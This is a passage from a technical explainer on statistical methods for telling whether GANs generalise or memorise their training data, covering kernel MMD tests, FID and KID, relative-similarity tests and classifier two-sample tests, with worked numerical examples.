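# Testing whether GANs generalise or memorise: two-sample tests, latent recovery and related methods

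## What GANs learn, and what counts as memorising

A generative adversarial network (GAN) is a machine-learning model that learns from a collection of real examples, most often images, and produces new ones. It consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, and the discriminator estimates whether a sample is real or came from the generator. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets* in 2014.

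People who train a GAN usually want new images from the same distribution as the real ones. A network with millions of parameters might instead store some of its training images and return them, perhaps slightly altered. Memorisation is the general term for output that depends more on particular training examples than on the distribution they came from. It matters most when the training images are private or under copyright. *Detecting Overfitting of Deep Generative Networks via Latent Recovery* (Webster, Rabin and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of software that fills in missing parts of a face, which could copy part of one person's training photograph verbatim into another person's picture.

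Studies have reached different conclusions about how often GANs memorise. In *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2018) found that two early GANs overfitted only when they had very few training images. Webster and colleagues could not detect overfitting in GANs trained with the adversarial objective alone. But in *Reducing Training Sample Memorization in GANs by Training with Memorization Rejection*, Bai, Hsieh and colleagues (2022) report that many leading GANs produce samples more similar to the training set than held-out data are. These groups used different models and tests, so their results need not contradict each other.

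### The game and its objective

The generator $G$ takes a latent code $z$, a vector of random numbers from a simple distribution such as a Gaussian, and outputs a sample $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, the estimated probability that $x$ is real. Both networks train on one objective, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's updates push down:

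$$\min_G \max_D V(D,G) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1-D(G(z)))]$$

The first term is highest when $D$ gives real images a probability near 1, and the second is highest when $D$ gives generated images a probability near 0. Training alternates between updating $D$ on a small batch each of real and generated images and updating $G$ on a fresh batch of latent codes. Early in training, the generator's samples are poor and $D$ gives them probabilities near 0, so the second term gives $G$ almost no gradient. In practice, the generator's updates therefore often maximise $\log D(G(z))$ instead.

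For a fixed generator with distribution $p_g$, Goodfellow and colleagues proved that the best possible discriminator is

$$D^*(x) = \frac{p_{\text{data}}(x)}{p_{\text{data}}(x)+p_g(x)}$$

Substituting this into the objective gives $-\log 4$ plus twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence between $p_{\text{data}}$ and $p_g$. This divergence measures how much two distributions differ, and it is zero only when they are identical. At the optimum, the generator therefore matches the data distribution exactly, and $D(x)=\tfrac12$ everywhere. The proof assumes unlimited network capacity, which real networks lack.

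Training has access only to a finite training set, not to $p_{\text{data}}$. If $p_{\text{data}}$ is replaced by the empirical distribution, which puts equal weight on each training example and none anywhere else, the same argument shows that the optimal generator reproduces the empirical distribution, so it would return only training images. The objective therefore offers no protection against memorisation. Any protection has to come from the limits of the networks and from training that stops well short of the optimum. Goodfellow and colleagues suggested that it may help that the generator never receives a training image directly, only gradients that pass through the discriminator, so pieces of the input are not copied straight into its parameters. The generator could still memorise training images indirectly, through those gradients.

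### Why there is no likelihood to compare

Many statistical models assign a probability density to every possible data point. To check such a model for overfitting, one routinely compares the average log density (the log-likelihood) of the training data with that of held-out data, and a large gap means the model has overfitted.

Meehan, Chaudhuri and Dasgupta (2020), in *A Non-Parametric Test to Detect Data-Copying in Generative Models*, illustrate this with a kernel density estimator, which places a Gaussian bump of width $\sigma$ on each of the $n$ training points $x_i$ in $d$ dimensions:

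$$q_\sigma(x) = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_\sigma(x-x_i), \qquad h_\sigma(u) = (2\pi\sigma^2)^{-d/2}\,e^{-\|u\|^2/2\sigma^2}$$

Here $h_\sigma(u)$ is the height of a bump at displacement $u$ from its centre, and the density at $x$ is the average height of the $n$ bumps there. We sample from the estimator by picking a training point at random and adding Gaussian noise of width $\sigma$. Suppose the training points lie on a line at 0, 1 and 3, and a held-out point lies at 0.4.

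| Width $\sigma$ | Density at the training point 0 | Density at the held-out point 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| 0.1 | 1.33 | 0.0004 |
| 0.01 | 13.3 | about $10^{-346}$ |

As $\sigma$ shrinks towards zero, the training likelihood grows without limit, so choosing $\sigma$ by training likelihood alone would produce a model that copies the training set. The held-out likelihood collapses at the same time, and the gap between the two reveals the memorisation.

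A GAN offers no density to put in such a table. In his *NIPS 2016 Tutorial*, Goodfellow (2017) divides generative models into those that define an explicit density and those, GANs among them, that define one only implicitly, through the samples they produce. One can recover a density from a generator $g$ when $g$ is differentiable and invertible:

$$p_x(x) = p_z(g^{-1}(x))\left|\det\frac{\partial g^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

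The determinant accounts for how much $g$ stretches or squeezes volume near $x$. Invertibility requires exactly one latent code for each image, and so a latent code with as many dimensions as the image. GAN generators generally meet neither condition. DCGAN, an early convolutional GAN, maps a much shorter noise vector to a 64 × 64 image with three colour channels, or 12,288 numbers. The outputs of such a generator form a thin surface inside the space of all images. A real photograph will almost certainly lie off that surface, where the model gives it zero probability. This applies to both held-out and training photographs, except any training photograph that the generator reproduces exactly, so we cannot compute a gap between their likelihoods.

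Researchers have tried to estimate a likelihood anyway. Goodfellow and colleagues drew samples from the generator, centred a Gaussian on each, and measured the density of test images under the resulting distribution. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, their GAN scored 225 and a deep belief network, an older type of model, scored 138. They warned that the estimate has high variance and works badly in high dimensions. Borji (2018), in *Pros and Cons of GAN Evaluation Measures*, reviews later evidence that even for image patches of 6 × 6 pixels, the method needs a very large number of samples to come near the true value. Another technique, annealed importance sampling, is far more accurate but has to assume Gaussian noise around every output, which is not part of the GAN.

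A model can also have a high likelihood and still produce poor samples. If a mixture draws 99% of its samples from a bad model and 1% from a good one, its density is everywhere at least a hundredth of the good model's. Its log-likelihood is therefore lower than the good model's by at most $\log 100$, or about 4.6. That difference is small when log-likelihoods are in the hundreds, even though nearly every sample is poor.

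### Three data sets and four outcomes

Without a density, a test has to work from samples, which can come from three sets. The training set is the data the model learned from. The held-out set is real data from the same source, but isn't used in training. The generated set is the model's output.

Comparing the generated set only with the training set is not enough to detect memorising, because a generator that copies its training data would pass. A held-out set provides a baseline by showing how close new real examples normally come to the training set. This works only if the held-out set has no near-duplicates of training examples. If a photographer took five near-identical pictures of one room and the split put some in each set, held-out images will lie unusually close to training images, and a copying generator will look normal by comparison.

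Data-copying means that generated samples lie systematically closer to the training set than held-out data do. Meehan and colleagues define this precisely using a probability. The kernel density estimator with a tiny $\sigma$ shows data-copying alone. Its samples are all very close to 0, 1 or 3, but the three values appear equally often, so no part of the training data is missing.

Mode collapse is a lack of variety in a model's samples. Goodfellow and colleagues warned of it as "the Helvetica scenario", in which the generator maps too many latent codes to the same output. Xu and colleagues distinguish two forms. The model may leave out some clusters ("modes") of the real data, or it may merge several into one, possibly somewhere between them. Either can happen without copying. Meehan and colleagues give the example of data drawn equally from two Gaussians and a model that reproduces one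 perfectly but omits the other. Its samples are all new, and they come no closer to the training points than fresh real data from the Gaussian it reproduces. A generator can also both collapse and memorise, for example if it only ever returns the same ten training images.

A model that underfits has not learned the data well enough, and its samples tend to lie *further* from the training set than held-out data do. For example, setting $\sigma=5$ in the estimator above would scatter samples far outside the range from 0 to 3. Underfitting in one region of the data can hide copying in another, because the average distance over all samples can still be normal. Meehan and colleagues found both problems in a single variational autoencoder, another type of generative model, which they trained on MNIST. Its samples were too close to the training digits in one region and too far from them in another.

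A model that generalises produces samples that could pass for a second held-out set. They are as varied as real data and as close to the training set as held-out data is. Theorists have a stricter definition, which compares the distance between generated and real data, as measured on finite samples, with the distance between the full distributions.

### Deciding whether a difference is real

Two finite samples from the same distribution will differ somewhat by chance. Statisticians therefore start from a null hypothesis, the assumption that there is no real difference, and calculate how surprising the data would be if it were true.

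Suppose we pair 20 generated images with 20 held-out images and record which image in each pair is closer to its nearest training image. The null hypothesis is that the model has learned the true distribution, in which case each outcome is like a fair coin toss. Suppose the generated image is closer in 15 pairs. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null hypothesis is true, which is different from the probability that the model did not copy. Here it is the chance of 15 or more heads in 20 tosses, or 2.1%.

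Before looking at the data, the tester fixes a significance level, commonly 5%, and rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below it. A type I error is rejecting a null hypothesis that is true, and the significance level limits how often this happens. A type II error is failing to reject a null hypothesis that is false. The power of a test is the probability of avoiding a type II error, and it depends on the size of the effect and the amount of data. With 20 pairs, the tester needs at least 15 "closer" results to reject at the 5% level (14 would give a p-value of 5.8%). If the model copies so heavily that its images are closer 80% of the time, the test has a power of 80%. If they are closer only 60% of the time, the power is 13%, though it rises to about 86% with 200 pairs. A paper's finding of no significant copying is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how many samples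 it used and how strong an effect they could have revealed.

The null hypothesis of a two-sample test is that both sets of samples come from the same distribution. Rejecting it for generated and held-out images shows that the model is imperfect, which is expected of a GAN, but doesn't show whether the cause is copying, mode collapse or underfitting.

### Measuring distance between images

Calling one image "closer" than another requires a way to measure distance. Euclidean distance, the obvious choice, is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. It is a poor measure of how similar two images look, because it can place a featureless image closer to the original than a slightly shifted copy. For example, shifting a row of alternating black and white pixels with values 0, 1, 0, 1 by one pixel gives 1, 0, 1, 0, which is at a distance of 2 from the original. A uniform grey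 row of 0.5s is at a distance of only 1.

Xu and colleagues found the same trouble in real photographs. They took two separate sets of 2,000 real images and, in one of them, shifted some images by up to 4 pixels or rotated them by up to 15 degrees. In pixel space, every distance-based score they tried indicated that the altered images came from a different distribution. They also simulated mode collapse by replacing clusters of images with their averages. The Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one must move the points of one set to turn it into the other, was then smaller between the collapsed set and real images than between two sets of real images.

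The usual remedy is to measure distance in a feature space. A network $\phi$, usually one already trained to classify photographs, maps each image $x$ to the activations of an inner layer, $\phi(x)$. The distance between two images is then $\|\phi(x)-\phi(x')\|_2$. When Xu and colleagues did this with a 34-layer network trained on ImageNet photographs, the shifts and rotations no longer changed the scores, and the simulated collapse raised all of them, as it should. Other trained networks gave very similar trends. The choice of features still determines what counts as a copy, so features that ignored the differences between faces would make images of two different people look like copies.

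The most popular score of this kind is the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Its features come from Inception, an image classifier. One computes the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the features for the real images ($r$) and for the generated ones ($g$), treats both sets as Gaussian, and takes the distance between the Gaussians:

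$$\text{FID} = \|\mu_r-\mu_g\|_2^2 + \operatorname{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

$\operatorname{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. Lower scores are better. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference of the means plus the squared difference of the standard deviations, so means of 0 and 1 with standard deviations of 2 and 1 give an FID of 2. Mode collapse tends to make the generated features less spread out than the real ones, which increases the second term.

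A generated set that copies the training set exactly has the same mean and covariance, so its FID against the training set is zero, the best possible score. One test for copying is to compute FID against held-out images as well and measure the gap between the two scores. When Xu and colleagues planted training images in a simulated generated set, the gap grew with their share. But a large training set has nearly the same mean and covariance as a large held-out set, so even wholesale copying may leave very little gap. Webster and colleagues found generators whose memorisation standard scores like FID did not detect.

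### Showing neighbours and interpolating

The first evidence that GANs do not memorise was visual. Goodfellow and colleagues printed the nearest training example beside a selection of generated images, so that readers could see that the two differed. They also moved in a straight line between pairs of latent codes and showed the digits that the generator produced along the way. The reasoning is that a generator that only looked up stored images would jump from one to the next, whereas a gradual change between digits suggests that it has learned something about the shapes in between. Both displays became customary in GAN papers.

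Showing neighbours has a serious flaw when the search uses pixel distance. Webster and colleagues found that on aligned celebrity portraits the search was surprisingly good at finding faces in the same pose, but that mirroring an image was enough to defeat it. If a generator outputs a mirrored copy of a training photograph in which a woman looks to the left, the nearest training image by pixels is likely to be some other person looking to the right, so the reader concludes that nothing was copied. A copy shifted by a few pixels can also escape the search, for the reason the striped row shows. Adding mirrored and shifted versions of every training image to the search would cover only the alterations somebody has thought of. Webster and colleagues instead searched the generator's possible outputs for the closest match to a given training image.

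Even with a perfect nearest-neighbour search, pictures of generated samples beside their closest training images lack a baseline. Handwritten 1s look much alike, so a generated "1" will have a close neighbour in MNIST however well the model generalises. To judge how close is too close, a reader needs the distances from held-out digits to their nearest training images.

Interpolation is weaker evidence of generalisation than it looks. Standard neural networks are continuous functions, so there is always some gradual path between any two outputs. A generator for the three-point example could map almost every latent code very close to 0, 1 or 3, with steep but continuous transitions between them. Nearly all of its random samples would be copies, but a latent path through one of these transitions would still produce intermediate values.

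## Kernel two-sample tests

A two-sample test needs a statistic that tends to be small when two sets of samples come from the same distribution and large when they do not. Kernel tests compute this statistic from the similarities between pairs of samples. Comparing average images instead would miss most differences, and a histogram over thousands of pixels would have far more cells than there are images. *A Kernel Two-Sample Test* (Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues, 2012) sets out the standard kernel test, whose statistic is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD).

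### The maximum mean discrepancy

A kernel $k(a,b)$ is a function that measures how similar two data points are. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

$$k(a,b) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|a-b\|^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

It equals 1 when the points are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth $\sigma$ sets how quickly it falls. Let $x$ and $x'$ be independent draws from a distribution $P$, and $y$ and $y'$ independent draws from $Q$. Then

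$$\text{MMD}^2(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}[k(x,x')] + \mathbb{E}[k(y,y')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(x,y)]$$

The first two terms are the average similarities within each distribution, and the third uses the average similarity across them. If $P$ and $Q$ are the same, all three averages are equal and the expression is zero.

Every kernel is an inner product of features, $k(a,b)=\langle\varphi(a),\varphi(b)\rangle$, so the squared MMD is the squared distance between the mean features of $P$ and $Q$ and can never be negative. With the kernel $k(a,b)=ab$ on ordinary numbers, the only feature is the number itself, so the MMD is the absolute difference between the two means and does not reflect any other difference between $P$ and $Q$. The Gaussian kernel corresponds to infinitely many features, and its MMD is zero only if $P$ and $Q$ are identical. Statisticians call a kernel with this property characteristic.

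Given $m$ samples $x_i$ from $P$ and $n$ samples $y_j$ from $Q$, Gretton and colleagues estimate the squared MMD by

$$\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(x_i,x_j) + \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq j}k(y_i,y_j) - \frac{2}{mn}\sum_{i,j}k(x_i,y_j)$$

The first two sums leave out each point's similarity to itself, which would push the estimate up. This makes the estimator unbiased, meaning its average over many repetitions is the true value.

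For the samples {0, 1} and {2, 3} with $\sigma=1$, the two points within each sample are 1 apart, so their similarity is $e^{-1/2}$, or 0.607. The four pairs across the samples are (0, 2), (0, 3), (1, 2) and (1, 3). Their similarities are 0.135, 0.011, 0.607 and 0.135, which average 0.222. The estimate is 0.607 + 0.607 − 2 × 0.222, or about 0.77.

The MMD takes its name from an equivalent definition, as the largest gap between a function's average over $P$ and its average over $Q$, among a certain class of smooth functions. The function with the largest gap is called the witness function. Up to scale, its value at a point is the point's average similarity to the first sample minus its average similarity to the second. In the example this is 0.73 at the point 0, zero at 1.5 and −0.73 at 3. For a GAN, the peaks and troughs of the witness function are at images that the generator produces too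 often or too rarely.

### Setting the threshold by permutation

Whether 0.77 is large depends on the kernel, the data and the number of samples. To judge this, a permutation test pools the two samples, then repeatedly splits the pool at random into two sets of the original sizes and recomputes the statistic. If both samples came from the same distribution, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so the original value should be typical of the recomputed values.

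There are three ways to divide the points 0, 1, 2 and 3 into two pairs. The original division, {0, 1} and {2, 3}, gives 0.77, {0, 3} and {1, 2} give −0.12, and {0, 2} and {1, 3} give −0.64. An unbiased estimator must sometimes give negative values when the true value is zero. The original division gives the largest value, but a random division would match it one time in three, so the p-value is 1/3. With two points in each sample, the test cannot reject the hypothesis of equal distributions at the 5% level, however far apart the samples are. With four points in each, there are 35 divisions, and the smallest possible p-value is 2.9%.

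Larger samples have too many divisions to list, so the tester draws $B$ of them at random. *MMD Two-sample Testing in the Presence of Arbitrarily Missing Data* (2024) defines the threshold at significance level $\alpha$ as the $\lceil\alpha(B+1)\rceil$-th largest value in the set containing the observed value and the $B$ permuted ones. The test rejects if the observed value exceeds this threshold. With 999 permutations and a level of 5%, the threshold is the 50th largest of 1,000 values. Permutation tests keep their false-alarm rate within the chosen level at any sample size (*Computational-Statistical Trade-off in Kernel Two-Sample Testing with Random Fourier Features*, 2024).

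Gretton and colleagues also derived thresholds that require no resampling, using bounds that hold for every distribution. On gene-activity measurements from healthy and tumour tissue, with 25 samples of each and 12,600 dimensions, these thresholds were so high that the tests never detected a difference. When the threshold was instead set by resampling the pooled data, the MMD test missed the difference only 1% of the time.

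### Bandwidth and dimension

With a characteristic kernel, the test will detect any difference given enough samples. The number needed depends on the kernel's shape and bandwidth. In the example above, a bandwidth of 0.1 makes all the points dissimilar to one another and gives an estimate of zero. A bandwidth of 10 makes them all look alike and gives an estimate of 0.03.

*Bellman Contraction under MMD* (2026) compares kernels by the power of their permutation tests, because squared MMD values are not comparable across kernels. The bandwidth with the largest MMD is therefore not necessarily the best. For example, multiplying a kernel by 100 would multiply the MMD² by 100, but it would also multiply all the permuted values by 100, so the test would not change.

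The usual rule of thumb, the median heuristic, sets $\sigma$ to the median distance between points in the pooled data, which is 1.5 in the example. It often works, but it fails when the distributions differ on a much finer scale than the data as a whole. *Generative Models and Model Criticism via Optimized Maximum Mean Discrepancy* (Sutherland, Tung and colleagues, 2016) illustrates this with 25 clusters of points on a five-by-five grid. The clusters are round in one distribution and stretched in the other. The median distance mostly reflects the spacing of the grid, so the heuristic always gave a bandwidth too large to detect the clusters' shape.

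The problem is worse in high dimensions. Suppose each image is a list of $d$ independent standard normal numbers. The squared distance between two images has a mean of $2d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt{8d}$. A 64 × 64 colour image has 12,288 numbers, so the mean is 24,576 and the standard deviation is 314. All pairs of images are therefore almost equally far apart, and their similarities are almost equal. If a generator shifts one of the numbers by one standard deviation, the average squared distance between real and generated images rises by 1, which is small compared with the standard deviation of 314. In one dimension, the same error would raise the average from 2 to 3.

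Pixels in real photographs are strongly dependent, so the effective dimension of photographs is lower than their pixel count. High dimension also does not reduce power if the two distributions differ in every coordinate. When Gretton and colleagues compared Gaussians whose variances differed in every coordinate, using 250 samples from each and up to 2,500 dimensions, their test performed better as the dimension grew. Power falls when the difference is confined to a few directions and the kernel weights all directions equally.

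### Training the kernel

One remedy is to learn from the data which directions matter. Sutherland and colleagues choose the kernel that makes the test most powerful. When each set has $m$ samples and $m$ is large, the power is approximately

$$\Phi\left(\frac{\text{MMD}^2}{\sqrt{V_m}} - \frac{c_\alpha}{m\sqrt{V_m}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, $V_m$ is the variance of the estimate and $c_\alpha$ is the rejection threshold for $m$ times the estimate. The first term grows with $\sqrt m$ and the second shrinks, so for large samples the best kernel is the one with the highest ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. Gradient ascent can maximise an estimate of this ratio. The kernel must be trained on one part of the data and tested on another, since a kernel tuned to the chance differences between two samples would find those differences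 again when tested on the same samples.

Sutherland and colleagues tried this on a GAN trained on MNIST digits. The GAN's creators had called its output indistinguishable from the real digits, and human annotators could tell the two apart only 52.4% of the time, barely better than guessing. Small pixel artefacts would have made the two sets trivial to separate statistically, so Sutherland and colleagues first rounded every pixel to black or white. They then trained a Gaussian kernel with a separate weight for each pixel, using 2,000 samples, and tested it 100 times on other samples. The p-value was at most 0.001 every time. With a single tuned bandwidth and no pixel weights, the power at the 1% level was 57%, and with the median heuristic it was 42%.

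The trained kernel also helped explain the difference. Its largest weights lay around the edges of the images and along a central vertical line. The witness function showed that the GAN produced slightly too many slanted strokes and too few upright 1s, although its overall proportion of 1s was about right. A person looking at individual digits would be unlikely to notice this.

Pixel weights are the same everywhere in the space of images, whereas the difference between two distributions may change from one region to another. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, therefore build the kernel from a neural network $\phi$:

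$$k(x,y) = \big[(1-\epsilon)\,\kappa(\phi(x),\phi(y)) + \epsilon\big]\,q(x,y)$$

Here $\kappa$ is a Gaussian kernel on the network's features, $q$ is a Gaussian kernel on the raw images, and $\epsilon$ is a number between 0 and 1. The term with $\epsilon$ keeps the kernel characteristic even if the network discards information. Training again maximises the ratio of MMD² to its standard deviation. Liu and colleagues proved that, as the training sample grows, this procedure converges to the best kernel in the family if the family has a unique best kernel.

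They compared real MNIST digits with samples from DCGAN, the early convolutional GAN. The table gives the power at the 5% level.

| Images from each source | Gaussian kernel, tuned bandwidth | Deep kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 18.8% | 55.5% |
| 400 | 36.3% | 99.6% |
| 600 | 61.9% | 100% |
| 1,000 | 89.4% | 100% |

Much of this was due to the training objective. With 400 images, the same deep kernel had a power of 80.3% when the network was trained as a classifier, and 76.0% when it was trained to maximise the MMD without regard to variance.

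A test this sensitive will also detect differences unrelated to the generator. Liu and colleagues ran it on two sets of real photographs, the test set of the CIFAR-10 image collection and CIFAR-10.1, which other researchers later assembled as a fresh test set of the same kind. With about 1,000 images from each for testing, the deep kernel test rejected the null hypothesis 74% of the time. Held-out images therefore have to come from the same collection as the training set, or even a perfect generator would probably fail.

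### The Kernel Inception Distance and faster tests

Training a new kernel for every model is laborious, and it yields no common scale on which to compare them. *Demystifying MMD GANs* introduced a fixed alternative, the Kernel Inception Distance, or KID. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) defines it as the squared MMD between the Inception features of two sets of images, the same features that FID uses. The kernel is

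$$k(x,y) = \left(\frac1d x^\top y + 1\right)^3$$

where $d$ = 2,048 is the number of features. Raising the product to the third power means that KID compares the skewness of the features as well as their means and covariances. It does not assume that the features are Gaussian, and they are not, since none is ever negative and about 2% are typically exactly zero. The kernel isn't characteristic, however, so KID is blind to distributions of features that differ only in finer respects.

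KID's main advantage over FID is that it has an unbiased estimator. Between the CIFAR-10 training and test sets, whose true distance should be near zero, KID was already close to zero with 2,000 images from each, while FID was still about 8.1 with 10,000. FID scores are therefore comparable only when computed from the same number of images, and even then the bias can put two models in the wrong order. KID remains in use. *Generative Image Restoration and Super-Resolution using Physics-Informed Synthetic Data* (2025), a paper on microscope images, describes it as more reliable than FID on small datasets.

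The distance between the two halves of CIFAR-10 is near zero, so a generator that returned random training images would achieve the same near-perfect KID against the test set.

All these statistics compare every sample with every other, so 10,000 real and 10,000 generated images make about 200 million pairs. Gretton and colleagues offered a version that uses each sample only once, but Sutherland and colleagues note that it often needs around $m^2$ samples to match the power of the full test with $m$. Later methods lose less:

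- *A Permutation-free Kernel Two-Sample Test* (2022) changes the statistic so that no permutations are needed. The test is hundreds of times faster and loses a factor of about $\sqrt2$ in power.
- The 2024 work on random Fourier features replaces the kernel with an inner product of short random feature vectors, so the cost no longer grows with the number of pairs.
- *A Scalable Nystrom-Based Kernel Two-Sample Test with Permutations* (2025) approximates the kernel from a small subset of the points and keeps the permutation threshold.

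Aggregated tests try many bandwidths on the full data, so they do not need to set data aside to train a kernel. They use a stricter threshold to account for the number of bandwidths tried. The main difficulty in testing for memorisation is the null hypothesis, which none of these changes affects.

### Why replayed training images pass

Suppose a generator has stored $N$ training images and returns one at random each time, so it has learned nothing beyond its training set. A tester without the training set compares the generator's output with held-out images.

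Gretton and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that no two-sample test can guarantee its power at a fixed sample size. Suppose the generator has stored $m^2$ images from the real distribution and the tester draws $m$ of its outputs. If the generator has stored 10,000 images and the tester draws 100, the chance that all 100 are different is about 61%. (Gretton and colleagues give a lower bound of 63%, which is slightly too high for large $m$.) If they are all different, the tester has 100 independent images from the real distribution, and no test, kernel-based or otherwise, can distinguish them from any other real sample.

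When repeats do occur, most kernels barely register them. Let $\bar\kappa$ be the average similarity of two independent real images under a Gaussian kernel. Two outputs of the replaying generator are the same image with probability $1/N$, in which case their similarity is 1. Otherwise they are two independent real images, with an average similarity of $\bar\kappa$. The similarity between a generated and a held-out image also averages $\bar\kappa$. Averaged over possible training sets, the squared MMD is therefore

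$$\left[\frac1N + \left(1-\frac1N\right)\bar\kappa\right] + \bar\kappa - 2\bar\kappa = \frac{1-\bar\kappa}{N}$$

Suppose a generator replays its $N$ training images at random. With a Gaussian kernel, the expected squared maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between its output and the true distribution is less than $1/N$, which is 0.00002 for 50,000 images. Gretton and colleagues proved that the smallest MMD their test can detect shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of samples. The replaying generator's MMD shrinks at the same rate as $N$ grows, so with a fixed kernel the tester needs a number of samples comparable to the size of the training set to detect the replay.

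For one-dimensional standard normal data and a bandwidth of 1, the squared MMD is about $0.42/N$. With $m$ samples in each set, the estimate has a standard deviation of about $0.77/m$ under the null hypothesis. If $m$ is a tenth of $N$, the squared MMD is about a twentieth of a standard deviation, which is too small for the test to detect reliably. If $m$ is ten times $N$, it is more than five standard deviations, and the test will nearly always reject.

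It is easy to generate ten times as many images as the training set contains, but usually impossible to find that many held-out ones. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With those proportions, the signal in the normal example would be about a fifth of a standard deviation even with unlimited generated samples. A very narrow kernel does better if the copies are exact, because it responds almost only to repeated images, which start to appear once $m$ is around $\sqrt N$. The repeats could then be counted directly, without a kernel.

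### Asking which set is closer

A generator that replays its training images passes because the test never uses the training set. A test that includes the training set could check whether the generated images are closer to the training images than to the held-out ones. Bounliphone, Belilovsky and colleagues (2015) developed the statistical method for this comparison in *A Test of Relative Similarity For Model Selection in Generative Models*, although their purpose was to choose between models.

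Their test takes a reference set $X$ and two candidates, $Y$ and $Z$. The null hypothesis is that $Y$ is at least as close to $X$ as $Z$ is, or $\text{MMD}(X,Y)\le\text{MMD}(X,Z)$. The p-value is at most

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u(X,Y)-\widehat{\text{MMD}}{}^2_u(X,Z)}{\sqrt{V_{XY}+V_{XZ}-2C}}\right)$$

where $V_{XY}$ and $V_{XZ}$ are the variances of the two estimates and $C$ is their covariance. Both estimates use the same set $X$, so its chance peculiarities tend to move them together and largely cancel in the difference. Suppose the estimates are 0.012 and 0.008, each with a standard deviation of 0.003. If their correlation is 0.8, the p-value is 1.7%. If they were independent, as they would be if the tester used a separate half of the reference set for each, it would be at least 17%.

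Bounliphone and colleagues used real images as the reference and samples from two models as the candidates. They tried the test on variational autoencoders and on generative moment matching networks, which train a generator to minimise the MMD directly. The test favoured autoencoders trained on more data, as expected. *Demystifying MMD GANs* later used the same test to adjust the learning rate during GAN training. Every 2,000 steps, the training procedure tested whether the current generator's samples were significantly closer to real images than those from 20,000 steps earlier. It halved the learning rate after three consecutive tests found no significant improvement.

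In *Real-valued (Medical) Time Series Generation with Recurrent Conditional GANs*, Hyland, Esteban and Rätsch (2017) adapted the test to check for memorisation by changing the roles of the three sets. The generated set became the reference, and the held-out and training sets became the candidates $Y$ and $Z$. The null hypothesis is then that the generated data are at least as close to the held-out data as to the training data, which should be false if the generator has memorised the training data.

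To protect patients' privacy, they wanted to publish synthetic intensive-care records instead of real ones, but a GAN that repeated its training data would leak the real records. They took data on 17,693 patients from a large hospital database, using four vital signs, including heart rate and blood oxygen, measured every 15 minutes over the first four hours of each stay. They also trained GANs on sine waves, random smooth curves, and MNIST digits, which the network generated one row at a time.

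| Data | Average p-value |
|---|---|
| Intensive-care records | 0.40 |
| MNIST, reduced to 14 × 14 pixels | 0.47 |
| MNIST, full resolution | 0.59 |
| Sine waves | 0.41 |
| Smooth curves | 0.07 |

Hyland and colleagues could not reject the null hypothesis in any of the five cases, and took this as a sign that the synthetic samples were no more similar to the training set than to the test set. This conclusion is too strong because they did not measure the test's power, for example by adding copies of training samples to the synthetic set and checking whether the test detected them.

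The three-sample test probably had low power. If a generator replayed all $N$ training records, its expected squared MMD from the held-out data would be $(1-\bar\kappa)/N$, as before. The unbiased estimate against the training data would average the same amount below zero, because it leaves out the similarity of each training record to itself. The gap between the two estimates would therefore average less than $2/N$, or 0.0002 for 10,000 patients. A real GAN also makes errors, which add noise to both estimates. As with FID scores, copying barely changes the gap because the training and held-out sets have such similar overall distributions. Meehan and colleagues later found copying that this test missed.

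## Classifier and nearest-neighbour two-sample tests

A classifier two-sample test (C2ST) trains a classifier to tell two sets of samples apart, then measures its accuracy on unseen examples. If both sets come from the same distribution, no classifier can be expected to beat chance. This makes the accuracy easier to interpret than a squared MMD of, say, 0.77, whose scale depends on the kernel. Jerome Friedman proposed the idea in 2003, and Lopez-Paz and Oquab analysed it and applied it to GANs in *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2016).

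### The five steps and the null distribution

For $n$ held-out real images and $n$ generated ones, the test runs as follows:

1. Label the real images 0 and the generated images 1.
2. Shuffle all the images and split them into a fitting part and a test part.
3. Train a classifier $f$ on the fitting part, so that $f(z)$ estimates the probability that an image $z$ is generated.
4. Compute the classifier's accuracy on the test part.
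5. Turn the accuracy into a p-value.

If the test part has $n_{\text{te}}$ images $z_i$ with labels $l_i$, the accuracy is

$$\hat t = \frac{1}{n_{\text{te}}}\sum_{i=1}^{n_{\text{te}}} \mathbb{1}\Big[\mathbb{1}\big(f(z_i)>\tfrac12\big)=l_i\Big]$$

where $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the statement after it is true and 0 otherwise.

Under the null hypothesis, the images hold no information about their labels, so each answer is like a fair coin toss. The number of correct answers therefore follows a binomial distribution, and for large $n_{\text{te}}$ the accuracy is approximately normal, with mean $\tfrac12$ and variance $1/(4n_{\text{te}})$. This holds for any classifier and any number of pixels, so the tester can compute the p-value without permutations.

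Suppose the classifier labels 53% of 2,000 test images correctly. The standard deviation under the null hypothesis is $\sqrt{1/8000}$, or 1.1 percentage points, so the result lies about 2.7 standard deviations above chance and the p-value is 0.4%. At the 5% level, the test rejects the null hypothesis for any accuracy above 51.8%.

Lopez-Paz and Oquab also derived the test's approximate power. If the classifier's true accuracy is $\tfrac12+\epsilon$ and the significance level is $\alpha$, the power is

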